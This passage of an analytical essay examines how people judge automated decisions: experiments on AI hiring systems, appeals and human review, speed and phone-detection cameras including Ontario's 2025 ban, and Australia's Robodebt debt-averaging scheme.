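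Payment records alone would not settle the question either. Both sides chose the AI Arbitrator, so they probably object to it less than most people would, and a party that refuses to pay can face enforcement in court. A fairer test would randomly assign disputes to the AI Arbitrator or an ordinary arbitrator, using only cases in which both sides accept either procedure, and compare how many losers pay before anyone threatens to go to court.

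## AI hiring systems: fair procedure weighed against fewer errors

People who read about the AI judge had to guess how often it was right, so their doubts about its procedure could not be separated from their doubts about its accuracy. To separate them, a study has to tell people the error rate and vary it independently of the procedure. Hiring suits such a study well because many people have already dealt with the software and know that it makes mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite a survey of executives in the US, the UK and Germany, in which 88% agreed that qualified candidates are screened out because their CVs do not match the job description exactly. Three quarters of the job seekers in their own experiment said an AI system had evaluated them before.

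### Eight choices between hiring systems

Wang and colleagues recruited 1,919 US job seekers through Prolific. Each saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and, for each pair, picked the one they would prefer to have evaluate them. The systems varied in six ways. The error rate was the share of qualified applicants that the system wrongly rejected: 10%, 20% or 30%. Decision authority also had three versions: the AI decided alone, the AI screened applicants before a human chose among the rest, or the AI made suggestions to a human who decided. The other four features were either available or not:

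- an appeal, meaning that a human would look again at a rejected application
- an opt-out, meaning that applicants could ask for a human evaluation from the start
- a meaningful explanation of the decision
- an independent audit for bias.

A computer picked each feature at random and independently of the others, so an appeal was as likely to appear with a 10% error rate as with a 30% one, and with an AI deciding alone as with a human. When researchers compare all the systems with an appeal to all those without one, the other differences therefore average out. Participants chose 57.9% of the systems with an appeal and 42.3% of those without, so an appeal raised the probability of being chosen by 15.6 percentage points.

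| Change to the system | Gain in choice probability |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 0.285 |
| Human involved, instead of AI alone | 0.272 |
| Appeal | 0.156 |
| Opt-out | 0.129 |
| Explanation | 0.128 |
| Bias audit | 0.068 |

These gains make it possible to weigh procedure against accuracy. Suppose one system leaves the decision to an AI with a 10% error rate, while the other involves a human but has a 30% error rate, and they are otherwise the same. Starting from an even chance, the AI gains 0.285 for its accuracy and loses 0.272 for the missing human:

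0.5 + 0.285 − 0.272 = 0.513.

The job seekers would split about 51 to 49 between the two systems, which is within the margin of error of a tie. The split would be this close even though they were imagining their own applications, and the system with a human would wrongly reject 30 of every 100 qualified applicants, compared with 10 for the AI.

The near tie depends on the range of error rates. Each percentage point of error removed adds about 0.014 to the probability that a system is chosen, so involving a human has the same effect as a 19-point gain in accuracy. If the AI were only five points more accurate than the system with a human, participants would choose it about 30% of the time. Wang and colleagues caution against treating these gains as the trade-offs individuals would make, because they average over people who care to different degrees. Still, 77% of participants chose systems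 with a human more often than systems without one, although eight choices per person is too few to measure anyone's preference precisely.

Having a human make the final decision seems to matter most. Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues found in four studies that people in the role of applicants rated algorithm-driven recruitment as less fair than recruitment by humans, whether or not an algorithm helped those humans. In *Who should be first?*, Jiang, Qin and colleagues (2023) found that a two-stage process seemed less fair when a human screened candidates and an AI made the final choice than when the AI screened and the human chose. Participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment also slightly preferred (by 0.030) a human who received the AI's suggestions to one who saw only the applicants the AI had let through.

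The bias audit added least, probably because it gives an individual applicant nothing to use. New York City's law on automated hiring tools nevertheless requires employers to commission one. Employers must also tell candidates how to request an alternative process, but according to Wang and colleagues, they do not have to provide one. The EU's data protection law comes closer to what these job seekers wanted, because it gives people a qualified right to human intervention and to contest a decision that a machine made alone.

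The experiment probably makes human involvement and appeals look better than they would in practice, because neither had any drawbacks. Real appeals take time and may fail. Wang and colleagues also point to evidence that human reviewers often defer to the recommendation they are supposed to check, or make the system less accurate when they intervene.

### Whether an appeal gains value as errors increase

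If people want an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, they should want it more when the system makes more mistakes. Suppose an appeal reverses half of the system's rejections of qualified applicants. Out of 100 qualified applicants, it would reverse five rejections at a 10% error rate and 15 at a 30% error rate. If each percentage point cut from the error rate is worth about 0.014, the value of the appeal should rise by 0.14, from 0.07 to 0.21.

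The measured rise from adding an appeal was 0.001. Wang and colleagues ran an equivalence test like the one in the coins experiment. They decided in advance to treat any change smaller than 0.05 in either direction as negligible, then checked whether the whole 90% interval around the estimate fell within that range. For the appeal it did, running from −0.020 to 0.022. Even at the top of that interval, participants would have expected an appeal to correct fewer than 8% of wrongful rejections.

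Participants also placed a surprisingly high value on the appeal when errors were rare. At a 10% error rate, an appeal that rescued every wrongly rejected applicant would cut errors by ten percentage points, which is worth about 0.14 if each point counts as much below 10% as above it. Participants valued the appeal at 0.150, at least as much as perfect error correction. This counts against the simple error-correction account, a version of the instrumental explanation of why procedure matters.

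The opt-out, the explanation and the audit also passed the test, with rises of 0.005, 0.010 and 0.012. These results are less informative than the one for the appeal. Nobody told participants how accurate the human evaluation behind the opt-out would be, and an audit checks for bias between groups, which can exist at any error rate. Human involvement failed the test. Its value was almost the same at the two lower error rates (0.285 and 0.289) and fell to 0.239 at the highest, the opposite of what the error-correction account predicts. The decline is not significant in a different statistical model, so Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from it.

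They see the findings as consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake, as a sign of standing and respect. But they also offer two explanations in which people care only about the outcome. Applicants may doubt that appeals work well at a company whose system makes many mistakes. If appeals corrected every wrongful rejection at a 10% error rate but only a third of them at 30%, they would save ten applicants in every hundred in both cases, so the option to appeal would be worth the same. Alternatively, applicants may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests. A general distrust of unaccountable systems could also produce this pattern.

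Participants may also have just counted each system's good points. Their average pay implies that they spent about five minutes on the whole survey, and they would have had to do some multiplication to work out what an appeal is worth at a given error rate. Someone in a hurry who gave a fixed amount of credit for each feature marked "available" would value an appeal equally at every error rate, even without caring about standing. One exploratory result fits this explanation. The slight preference for a human who sees every application did not grow with the error rate, even though such a person could catch the AI's wrongful rejections before they took effect.

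A future experiment could tell participants what share of wrongful rejections the appeal overturns, and vary that share. It could also include an appeal to a second AI. In this experiment, the appeal, the opt-out and human involvement all led to a person, so the results don't show whether participants wanted a second review or specifically a human one.

### Respect and individual consideration

Accuracy does not easily explain why participants valued human involvement so highly, because they could see every system's error rate. Unless they disbelieved the figures, they wanted something else from a human, perhaps attention to personal qualities that are hard to quantify.

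In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon tested this idea with 199 online participants, who read that a company was promoting or laying off half of its workforce. Those told that an algorithm had picked the workers rated the decision's fairness at 4.21 out of 7, compared with 4.92 among those told that managers had. Participants expected both to consider measurable things such as hours worked. But they thought the algorithm would give less weight than managers to leadership, attitude and potential (4.53 against 5.43), even though they thought it would consider more factors in total.

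The gap was much smaller in a second experiment, with 1,654 employees of a large private university who knew that personnel procedures were going to change. They read about a new process for deciding on promotions, layoffs and pay, run by either a "Human Resources Team" or a "Human Resources Algorithm". The algorithm scored 3.35 and the team 3.52. The choice of criteria made a bigger difference. A process that looked at leadership, attitudes and potential scored 3.58, while one that looked at profitability, hours and completed projects scored 3.30. An employer could therefore lose more goodwill by using crude measures than by using an algorithm.

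Newman and colleagues treat this mainly as a concern about accuracy, since a decision that ignores relevant facts is more likely to be wrong. They add that ignoring those facts can feel disrespectful. Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver*, put more weight on disrespect. Although they found that people suspect algorithmic evaluations of bias, they identify a perceived lack of respect and dignity as a crucial risk.

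In another experiment, which measured respect directly, 446 North American workers imagined that a manager or an AI had made a decision about them, such as whether to hire, train, promote or fire them. When the decision was good, workers felt that the manager had treated them with more dignity and respect than the AI. When it was bad, the difference was not significant. They felt more like an object when the AI decided, whether the decision was good or bad. In written comments, some said that an AI could be neither respectful nor disrespectful. This idea made up about 13% of the themes in comments on the AI, compared with less than 4% in comments on the manager.

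These comments support the relational account's prediction that a machine's courtesy carries no information about a person's standing. This may also explain why the manager had no clear advantage after bad news. If people take approval from another person as a compliment, they also take rejection as a snub, and they may find it easier to be turned down by a machine because it has no opinion of them.

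### When the decision goes against the applicant

Wang and colleagues' job seekers chose a procedure without knowing whether it would reject them. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review suggests that procedure should matter more to people who have just received a bad outcome. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, found this pattern for algorithms. In nine online surveys, each with 384 to 538 respondents, people read short descriptions of company decisions and rated the decisions' legitimacy on a hidden scale from −100 to 100. The decisions ranged from music suggestions to insurance claims and hiring at a grocery store.

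In the survey that added only the outcome, a bad outcome lowered legitimacy by 43.90 points after adjusting for the type of decision. The average ratings with and without an appeal were:

| | No appeal | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 33.23 | 35.83 |
| Bad outcome | −4.07 | 17.89 |

The appeal added 22 points when the outcome was bad and fewer than three when it was good, which halved the penalty for a bad outcome. These figures may exaggerate the benefit because they come from two surveys with different respondents. The average gain across them is about 12 points, but within the later survey an appeal added eight points compared with only telling people that a computer had decided.

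The other safeguards in Martin and Waldman's survey had little effect. An annual audit raised ratings by three points compared with notification, and hiring a professional to oversee the system made no detectable difference. Wang and colleagues found a large effect for human involvement, probably because the humans in their hiring experiment decided the case instead of overseeing a system. In Martin and Waldman's survey, using race as a factor lowered ratings more than omitting any safeguard did. It lowered the rating of a good outcome from 33.23 to −34.18, and an appeal raised it only to −24.59. A favourable outcome in these stories did not make a decision seem legitimate if the grounds were wrong, so neutrality still mattered.

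Machines may also have an advantage over people in neutrality. *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments with 2,794 participants, mostly on workplace disputes. In the first, 177 students imagined being an intern who had quarrelled with another intern over credit for a project. A manager or an AI system decided who would get the credit and a job offer. Students who lost rated the AI 0.72 points fairer than the manager on a seven-point scale, while those who won rated the two about the same. Among 421 American adults who imagined a dispute over a bonus, losers again rated the AI fairer, by 0.53 points.

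Choi and Chao's results don't necessarily contradict the evidence on respect, because they measured something different. Their participants rated how fair, unbiased and impartial the decision-maker was, so two of the three items concerned neutrality. People can believe that a machine is impartial and still feel that it treats them like an object. A further experiment traced the AI's advantage to the belief that it has no emotions. That advantage should be greater when people expect prejudice from a human, and there is some evidence that it is. In a separate experiment, unemployed women were more likely to choose an algorithm to evaluate their job chances when the alternative was a man than when it was a woman.

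The belief that AI is neutral is fairly easy to weaken. Choi and Chao told some participants who had lost a bonus that an AI can learn to copy the biases of human managers. Their estimates imply that the AI's lead over the manager was about 0.29 points without this warning and 0.16 with it.

To study behaviour, Choi and Chao also had 218 students click on dots as fast as possible. They then told each student that either an AI or a research assistant had found their practice round unsatisfactory and that they must do five more. Students thought the decision was fairer when it came from the AI, and those who thought it fairer scored higher in the final round. Choi and Chao conclude that the AI's perceived fairness improved performance. This conclusion is uncertain because they randomly assigned the decision-maker but not how fair students found the decision. Keen students may have both clicked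 faster and judged the decision more kindly.

All of these decisions were imaginary or trivial. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied a real decision with modest stakes: how presentation and project topics were allocated in 39 university courses. Students entered their preferences, and the same program assigned the topics in every course. Lecturers said that they had made the allocation themselves in about half of the courses, and that an AI had made it in the rest. The label made no difference to the 329 students' ratings of fairness, trust or satisfaction. For fairness, the data were about five times more likely if the label had no effect than if it had one. Telling students that the process was fair made no difference either.

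Students who thought they had done well in the allocation rated it much fairer. However, Esch and colleagues did not assign good and bad topics at random, and they asked students only afterwards how favourable the result was. Students who trusted the process may therefore have rated their topic more favourably. Students also lost little if they got their second choice, so the experiment does not show how people would react to a machine that refused them a job.

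### Applying to an employer whose system one doubts

People can prefer one of two systems without accepting either. Wang and colleagues also asked participants whether an employer that uses AI in hiring has the right to make decisions that way, and whether they would apply to such an employer. On a scale from 1 to 5, belief in the system's legitimacy averaged 2.85, just below the midpoint, and intention to apply averaged 3.24.

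The difference between the two averages is weak evidence that people submit to systems they doubt, because people can agree with one statement more than another without acting against their beliefs. Wang and colleagues do not use it as evidence of this. The individual answers are more direct evidence. About 150 participants (7.8%) rated legitimacy 1 or 2 but their intention to apply 4 or 5, so they expected to submit to a decision-maker that they thought had no right to decide. They were a small minority, but their answers show that an employer cannot treat receiving many applications as proof that applicants accept its methods.

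The obvious reason is that people need jobs. More than a third of the participants were unemployed, and refusing to deal with AI would rule out many employers. Applying also only means entering a process, so it is a milder form of compliance than obeying a rule, which usually means giving something up. The survey recorded intentions and did not track who applied.

Belief in legitimacy and intention to apply were still strongly correlated (0.65). Doubts about legitimacy may put some applicants off, although people who dislike AI in general would probably score low on both measures. Job seekers can look for another employer, and Wang and colleagues note that the results might differ where people have no alternative.

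## Speed cameras and AI traffic cameras

Drivers can't choose who enforces the speed limit, unlike job seekers, who can apply elsewhere if they dislike an employer's software. Authorities have used cameras to fine speeding drivers for decades, giving them almost no chance to be heard. Researchers have measured the effect on how people drive, so traffic cameras are the largest test of whether detection and fines alone can produce compliance. Cameras that work may still not last, as in the Canadian province of Ontario, which banned speed cameras in November 2025 even though they had been reducing speeding.

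### From the sensor to the fine

An ordinary speed camera doesn't need AI. A radar, laser or road sensor measures a vehicle's speed, and the device takes a photograph if the speed exceeds a set threshold. In Toronto, Provincial Offences Officers reviewed the images before laying a charge, according to the *Automated Speed Enforcement Program Evaluation* (2023), which the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) prepared for the city. In Queensland, Australia, the registered owner receives the notice by post and can pay, name the driver or dispute the fine. A driver who missed a sign hidden by a branch can explain this only after the penalty arrives, and only to someone who wasn't there.

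Cameras that detect phone use rely on AI. In New South Wales, software discards images of passing drivers that show no apparent offence and sends the rest to human reviewers, according to the NRMA, a motorists' organisation in the state. The state's phone cameras have been fully operational since March 2020 and have also enforced seat-belt rules since July 2024. South Australia has two human checks on its phone cameras, the second by a trained police officer, according to Think Road Safety's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

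Speed cameras and AI traffic cameras make different mistakes. An authority can check a speed reading against another instrument. When Toronto laid measuring tubes across the road at 23 camera sites, the tubes and the cameras gave very similar speeds. No second instrument can settle whether a dark object in someone's hand is a phone, so a person has to look. In New South Wales, human reviewers rejected over 15% of the seat-belt offences that the software had flagged, according to the motoring site WhichCar, which also reports a proposal to drop the state's human check. Critics of the proposal cite Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent people wrongly calculated benefit debts. Western Australia, which uses similar software, has withdrawn more than 2,000 of about 53,000 fines.

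More accurate software would not resolve every complaint. A driver in New South Wales can get a fine because an adult passenger wore a seat belt wrongly, and the NRMA wants drivers to be able to name the passenger instead.

### Effects on speeding, crashes and phone use

Cochrane's *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic crashes, injuries and deaths?*, a 2010 review of 35 studies, found that average speeds fell with cameras in every study that reported average speeds. Compared with roads without cameras, the share of vehicles speeding fell by 14% to 65%. All 28 studies that counted crashes found 8% to 49% fewer near the cameras. The reviewers judged the studies to be of moderate quality at best and too different from one another to average, so the evidence is stronger on the direction of the effect than on its size.

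The meta-analysis *Speed cameras, section control, and kangaroo jumps* estimated that speed cameras reduce crashes by about 20%. Its estimate for fatal crashes was 51%, but regression to the mean may have inflated that figure. Authorities tend to put cameras where an unusual number of people have recently died, and deaths in such places usually fall the following year even without a camera.

From 2020, Toronto moved 50 speed cameras between school zones every few months. On roads with a 40 km/h limit, 51.7% of vehicles were speeding before a camera was installed and 29.2% while it was operating. Across all the roads, SickKids estimated a 45% fall in the proportion of vehicles speeding, after adjusting for differences such as the type of road.

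The first round of cameras helps separate the effect of a reminder from that of a fine. From January to July 2020, signs announced the cameras and the cameras recorded speeds, but nobody received a ticket. On 40 km/h roads, speeding fell from 49% of vehicles to about 45% in this period, and then to 28% once ticketing began. On 30 km/h roads, it did not fall until ticketing began. The warning did affect the fastest drivers, since the share going more than 20 km/h over the limit on 40 km/h roads fell from 2.1% to 0.8%. Pandemic lockdowns emptied the roads for part of the warning period and may have led people to drive faster, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that most of the drivers who slowed down did so because of the fine.

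Phone cameras seem to have had a large effect too. In a 2019 trial in New South Wales, cameras photographed 8.5 million vehicles and detected illegal phone use in about 1.2% of them, according to TechRadar's *NSW’s smartphone-detecting traffic cams go live this weekend*. The NRMA reports that fines for phone use fell from 19,718 in March 2023 to 6,751 in October 2026, the lowest monthly figure since the cameras arrived, even though some cameras had begun checking traffic in both directions. If the cameras make the planned 135 million checks a year, October's figure is about one fine for every 1,700 checks, compared with one detection for every 85 vehicles in the trial. Not every detection leads to a fine, and some drivers have probably learned to hold their phones out of sight, so phone use has probably fallen by less than this comparison suggests.

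Human review becomes more important as compliance improves, because a larger share of the software's flags are false. Suppose the software flags every offender and also wrongly flags one innocent driver in 10,000. If 1.2% of drivers are using a phone, fewer than one flag in a hundred is false. If only 0.06% are, which is roughly October's rate, about one flag in seven is false, even though the software is just as accurate. A government that removed human review because few people still broke the rule would be removing it when a flagged driver was more likely to be innocent.

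### Slowing down for the camera

Drivers respond most where they know there is a camera. TØI, a Norwegian transport research institute, found that injury crashes fell by 22% on stretches running from 100 metres before a camera to one kilometre past it. It found no significant fall when it extended the stretch to three kilometres past the camera. Some drivers brake for the camera and then speed up again, which researchers call kangaroo driving. *The effectiveness of fixed speed cameras on Iranian taxi drivers* found that taxi drivers did this less near clusters of cameras than near single ones.

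The motorists' club CAA surveyed Ontario drivers in 2025. According to refdesk.ca, 73% said they slowed down when approaching a camera, but only 52% said they did not speed up after passing it.

Section control counters kangaroo driving by measuring a vehicle's average speed between two cameras, so drivers cannot avoid detection just by braking at each one. *Evaluation of the crash effects of section control* (Høye, 2014) studied 14 sites in Norway and found that the number of people killed or severely injured between the cameras fell by about half. Injury crashes also fell by 46% in the three kilometres beyond the second camera, so drivers do not seem to have made up for lost time there. The deterrence condition predicts the effect between the cameras, where the chance of detection stays high, but it does not explain the drop beyond them, which is possibly due to habit.

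However, the habit of driving more slowly does not seem to last long after a camera is removed. SickKids had speeds measured at 39 Toronto sites between four and six weeks after the city moved the cameras elsewhere. At the 26 sites with a 40 km/h limit, about 48% of vehicles were speeding before the camera came, 29% while it was there and 43% after it left. Roughly 70% of the improvement had therefore disappeared within six weeks. The hospital's later summary, *Automated speed enforcement significantly reduces speeding in Toronto school zones*, reports a full return to the original level. On either account, most of the drivers who had slowed down had not come to see the limit as worth obeying for its own sake.

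### A more considerate letter

Even if cameras get most of their effect from fines, fair treatment could add to it. A field experiment in Queensland in 2017 tested this with about 16,000 drivers whom cameras had caught speeding. All of them received the usual notice, and half also received a letter explaining how the authorities set speed limits, how many people die because of speeding and how the state spends the fines. *Camera or cop* (Truelove, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that drivers aged 25 and over who got the letter were 11% less likely to commit another speeding offence in the next year. The letter had no detectable effect on younger drivers or on other traffic offences.

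Unlike the Queensland breath-test trial, this experiment measured what drivers did afterwards. It is therefore some of the best evidence that the way an automated system treats people can affect compliance. But the letter conveyed respect and good motives without giving drivers a chance to be heard. It also contained facts about road deaths that might have slowed drivers down regardless of its tone. The experiment measured only further recorded offences, so drivers who kept speeding but had become better at spotting cameras would be counted as complying.

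Comparing visible and hidden cameras provides a second, weaker test of whether perceived fairness affects how people drive. Australian drivers tend to regard visible cameras as fairer. If perceived fairness had a strong effect, visible cameras should work better, but the UK's College of Policing reports that a meta-analysis found no evidence of a difference in speeding or collisions. The uncertainty about where hidden cameras are may offset the effect of drivers seeing them as less fair.

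### Ontario's ban

Ontario authorised municipal speed cameras in school zones and other designated safety zones in 2017. Toronto began with 50 in 2020 and had 150 by early 2025. Opposition grew with the programme. Vandals repeatedly attacked the camera on Parkside Drive, a road beside a large park. By April 2025 someone had allegedly cut it down for the fourth time in recent months, according to a photograph caption in *Speeding on this Toronto street up more than 500%* (Wilson, 2026). The blogger Marshall notes in *One more sign should do it…* (2026) that nobody was ever arrested. The cameras could identify speeding cars, but the programme still depended on ordinary policing to protect the cameras from vandals.

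Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, called the cameras a "cash grab" and promised to ban them. The Pointer's *Feeling the need for speed* (2026) describes a letter in which 22 mayors and municipal officials objected, citing the 45% fall in speeding. The ban took effect on 14 November 2025.

City staff then measured speeds at the former camera sites. The City of Toronto's *Safety Impacts of Cancellation of the ASE Program* (2026) compares 104 of them:

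| Speed | While cameras operated | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| At or below the limit | 79.6% | 56.2% |
| 1–10 km/h over | 18.4% | 35.7% |
| 11–15 km/h over | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| 16 km/h or more over | 0.6% | 2.9% |

The first row follows from the other three. Of every 100 vehicles, about 56 kept to the limit without a camera, about 23 more did so only when there was one, and about 20 were speeding either way. The city did not follow individual drivers, so these are net figures. Some of the 56 were probably stuck behind slower cars or worried about the police, so the figure does not mean that 56% of drivers respect the limit.

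The study had no comparison sites, and the season or the weather may account for part of the change. But speeds rose at 101 of the 104 sites, according to *Speeding spiked in Toronto after province pulled speed cameras* (The Canadian Press, 2026), which would be very unlikely if the ban had made no difference. *Concerns grow as speeds increase at former Ottawa photo radar camera spot* (Marano, 2026) also reports faster driving in Ottawa.

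Some of the reported percentage increases in speeding sound more dramatic than they are, because so few people drove very fast past a working camera. Global News' *Group blames speed camera removal for 560% increase in speeding* reports a road-safety group's figures from illuminated speed signs on Parkside Drive. In the city's own data, the share of vehicles at least 16 km/h over the limit rose by about 380%, from about one in 170 to one in 34. The increase still matters because the fastest drivers are the most dangerous.

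It is too early to tell whether more people have died. Toronto had 25 fatal collisions from December 2025 to May 2026, compared with 16 to 25 in the same months of each of the previous four years. With numbers this small, chance could easily produce the difference. Only two of the 25 collisions happened within 100 metres of a former camera site.

### Why drivers object, and why some programmes survive

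Wells (2008), in *Techno-Fix Versus the Fair Cop*, studied British drivers caught speeding by cameras. According to Truelove and colleagues, these drivers accepted that cameras treat everyone alike but still thought them unfair, because a camera cannot consider circumstances or listen to an explanation. They preferred a police officer with discretion. Truelove and colleagues also surveyed 292 drivers about enforcement of phone rules. These drivers rated police officers as fairer than AI cameras, especially on listening, respect and politeness, though the differences were small to moderate.

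However, people who have just been fined are not impartial. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review suggests that they look for faults in the procedure more than other people do. They may also object to more than the fine. *Individualism and identity*, a study of resistance to cameras in the UK, argues that drivers who see themselves as respectable resent being classed as deviant. That resentment comes from the accusation, though a hearing might soften it.

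Unfair procedure also fails to explain why Ontario abolished its cameras and New South Wales kept its own, because drivers in New South Wales get no more of a hearing. The standard fine there for phone use is 434 Australian dollars plus five demerit points, and WhichCar cites a report that phone and seat-belt cameras raised more than $400 million in five years. The state also installed the phone cameras without warning signs, whereas Toronto gave drivers 90 days' notice. Harsh penalties, high revenue and a lack of warning are therefore not enough to end a camera programme. Even the NRMA, which represents motorists, strongly supports the phone cameras and objects mainly to the missing signs.

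One difference is the rule being enforced. About 1% of drivers in the New South Wales trial were breaking the phone rule, and few people would defend texting at the wheel. In Toronto's school zones, the cameras penalised speeding, which more than half of drivers were doing before the cameras came. An article in Traffic Technology Today suggests that acceptance can also depend on whether drivers think the limit is reasonable. A limit can seem too low on a road that feels fast, and one commentator in CP24 (2025) said that many roads are designed to feel like small highways. But dislike of speed limits cannot be the whole explanation either, because Sweden is still adding speed cameras (Jacobs, 2026, *När fartkameror släcks*).

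The Ontario programme was not especially unpopular either. According to refdesk.ca, 73% of drivers in the CAA survey, conducted in the same year as the ban, supported cameras in places such as school zones. Party ideology is not an obvious cause of the ban, since Ford's government was already in office when Toronto installed its first cameras.

The division of power probably mattered more. Ontario's municipalities ran the cameras and used the fines, but the province could ban the cameras. Just before the ban took effect, Toronto's council asked the province to cover $31.2 million for school crossing guards and $3.9 million for 18 traffic officers, which the fines were paying for. The province could therefore please drivers who resented the fines, while cities lost the revenue. In New South Wales and Sweden, the government that could abolish the cameras is also responsible for running them.

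The accusation of revenue raising is partly about fair treatment, because people who make it are saying that the authority's motives can't be trusted. Toronto spent much of the money on road safety, but a driver opening a fine had little reason to know that. A letter like Queensland's might have helped. Nobody seems to have surveyed opponents of Ontario's cameras on how they rank their reasons, so distrust of the cities' motives may have done more damage than dislike of paying. The lack of a hearing is a less likely cause, since drivers got no better hearing in places that kept their cameras.

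## Automated benefit debts in Australia and the Netherlands

Speed cameras mostly fine people who were speeding, but between 2015 and 2019 an Australian scheme that became known as Robodebt demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people without establishing that they owed any. The government recovered money from most of them. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraudulently claiming childcare benefits. In both countries, people had a lot at stake and little chance of correcting the authority's mistakes.

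### How averaging created debts

Australian law based many benefits on what a person earned each fortnight, so recipients had to declare their earnings every two weeks. The Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, compared these declarations with the annual income employers had reported to the tax office. If the two did not match and the recipient did not explain why, the department's software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of work the employer had stated. Employers could give the whole financial year as that period, so the software often averaged over a full year even when someone had worked for only part of it.

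Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian financial year. She then loses her job, claims benefit from January to June and truthfully declares no income. If her employer reported the earnings as covering the full year, the software spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each. Assume her benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight. These rates are invented and simpler than the real ones.

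| Per fortnight | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | Not claimed | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850, and a 10% penalty raises it to A$6,435. She owes nothing, because averaging the correct annual total assigns half of her wages to months when she earned none.

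Averaging does much less harm to someone who works fairly steadily while on benefit. The department later drafted a flyer about a woman named Susan, who earned A$3,300 over three fortnights on benefit. Averaging gave her a debt of A$1,015 instead of A$995 (Manthorpe, 2019, *Centrelink’s Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System*, a Commonwealth Ombudsman report). The A$20 difference would have given readers little idea of what averaging could do to someone who had been out of work for half the year. Most welfare recipients do not have steady earnings (Braithwaite, 2020, *Beyond the bubble that is Robodebt*).

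### From the letter to the debt collector

Before Robodebt, officials already compared tax and benefit records, but they used a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year they picked about 20,000 files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, from September 2016, the department sent about 20,000 letters a week. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later examined the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of its findings.

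The department wrote to recipients telling them to confirm or correct the employer's figure online. They now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff designing the letter left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would have to respond online. Many former recipients had moved or no longer checked their online accounts. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact.

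People who did not reply got a debt based on averaging. So did some people who replied honestly, logging on to confirm that their annual earnings figure was right without any warning that the department would spread it evenly over the year. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76% of those whose cases had gone through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

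The department deducted money from current benefits, took tax refunds or hired debt collectors to recover the debts. The New Daily (2023) reports that Centrelink approved a script in which collectors began their first call by demanding full payment that day. Some people learned of the debt only when a collector contacted them.

Recipients formally had a voice, since they could respond online and later ask for a review. But many never received the letter, and those who did could not easily dispute a calculation that nobody had explained. Reaching an official did not always help. Manthorpe describes a disabled man who had never worked but received a letter about wages that seem to have belonged to a relative at the same address. When his carer explained this, an official said the man should get documents from the relative's employer.

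The software applied one formula to everyone, as people expect of a neutral machine. Neutrality also requires decisions based on facts, but averaging replaced the facts with an assumption that people earned a steady income. Two people with the same annual income could therefore fare very differently depending on when they had earned it.

The 10% penalty was the clearest failure to treat recipients with respect, as it was based on the presumption that they had broken the law by failing to report income. According to the Commission, the scheme "made many people feel like criminals".

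### Who paid, disputed or ignored the debts

The best totals come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement. The government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them (88%).

That percentage includes money deducted from people's benefits, which required no compliance from them, so it is not a compliance rate. The published totals do not separate these deductions from payments people chose to make. Many who paid did so slowly. SBS's *$24m of $300m Centrelink debts collected* reported that by early 2017 the department had collected only 8% of the A$300 million it had demanded under the scheme, mostly because people had chosen repayment plans, some as low as A$5 a fortnight. The average debt was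 then about A$2,250, which would take 17 years to repay at that rate.

A person could reasonably pay a debt that they did not owe. Let D be the debt, q the chance that disputing it will cancel it, and k the cost of disputing it in time, money and worry. Disputing is worthwhile only if

q × D > k.

With a debt of A$2,250 and a 20% chance of success, the expected gain from disputing is A$450. Someone who would rather lose A$450 than spend weeks looking for old payslips will pay. An unexplained calculation lowers the chance of success, and a missing phone number makes disputing harder, so bad procedure can lead more people to pay. Braithwaite makes a similar argument, saying that people paid for peace of mind or to protect their credit rating and future benefits. People who pay for these reasons comply without accepting the scheme. In a poll that Braithwaite cites, most people who had heard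 of the scheme wanted the government to shut it down.

Formal disputes were rare. In response to criticism of the automatic penalty, the department wrote to 114,653 people to say they could ask for a review. Manthorpe reports that 4,857 of them got in touch and 707 requested a review, about 0.6% of those it wrote to. The department sent the letters by ordinary post and email, so it could not tell how many people had read them. Others gave the department new information without requesting a formal review, and it reduced or cancelled about 39,000 of the 351,000 debts it raised between July 2016 and August 2018.

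Many people did not respond. Of the about 899,000 cases the department opened in the same period, 351,000 led to debts and 119,000 were closed without one, leaving roughly 430,000 with neither outcome. Some of these were still in progress, but until early 2018 the department concentrated on people who contacted it and left the rest for later. According to an opposition politician's statement in Tasmanian Times, the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, told a Senate inquiry that it had underestimated how many people "would not engage".

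This silence should not be counted as defiance, because most people also failed to respond when a reply could bring them money. When the government later wrote to people who might be eligible for compensation, about 125,000 registered, fewer than three in ten of the 433,000, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Some of the others had probably moved, and some may have wanted nothing more to do with the agency.

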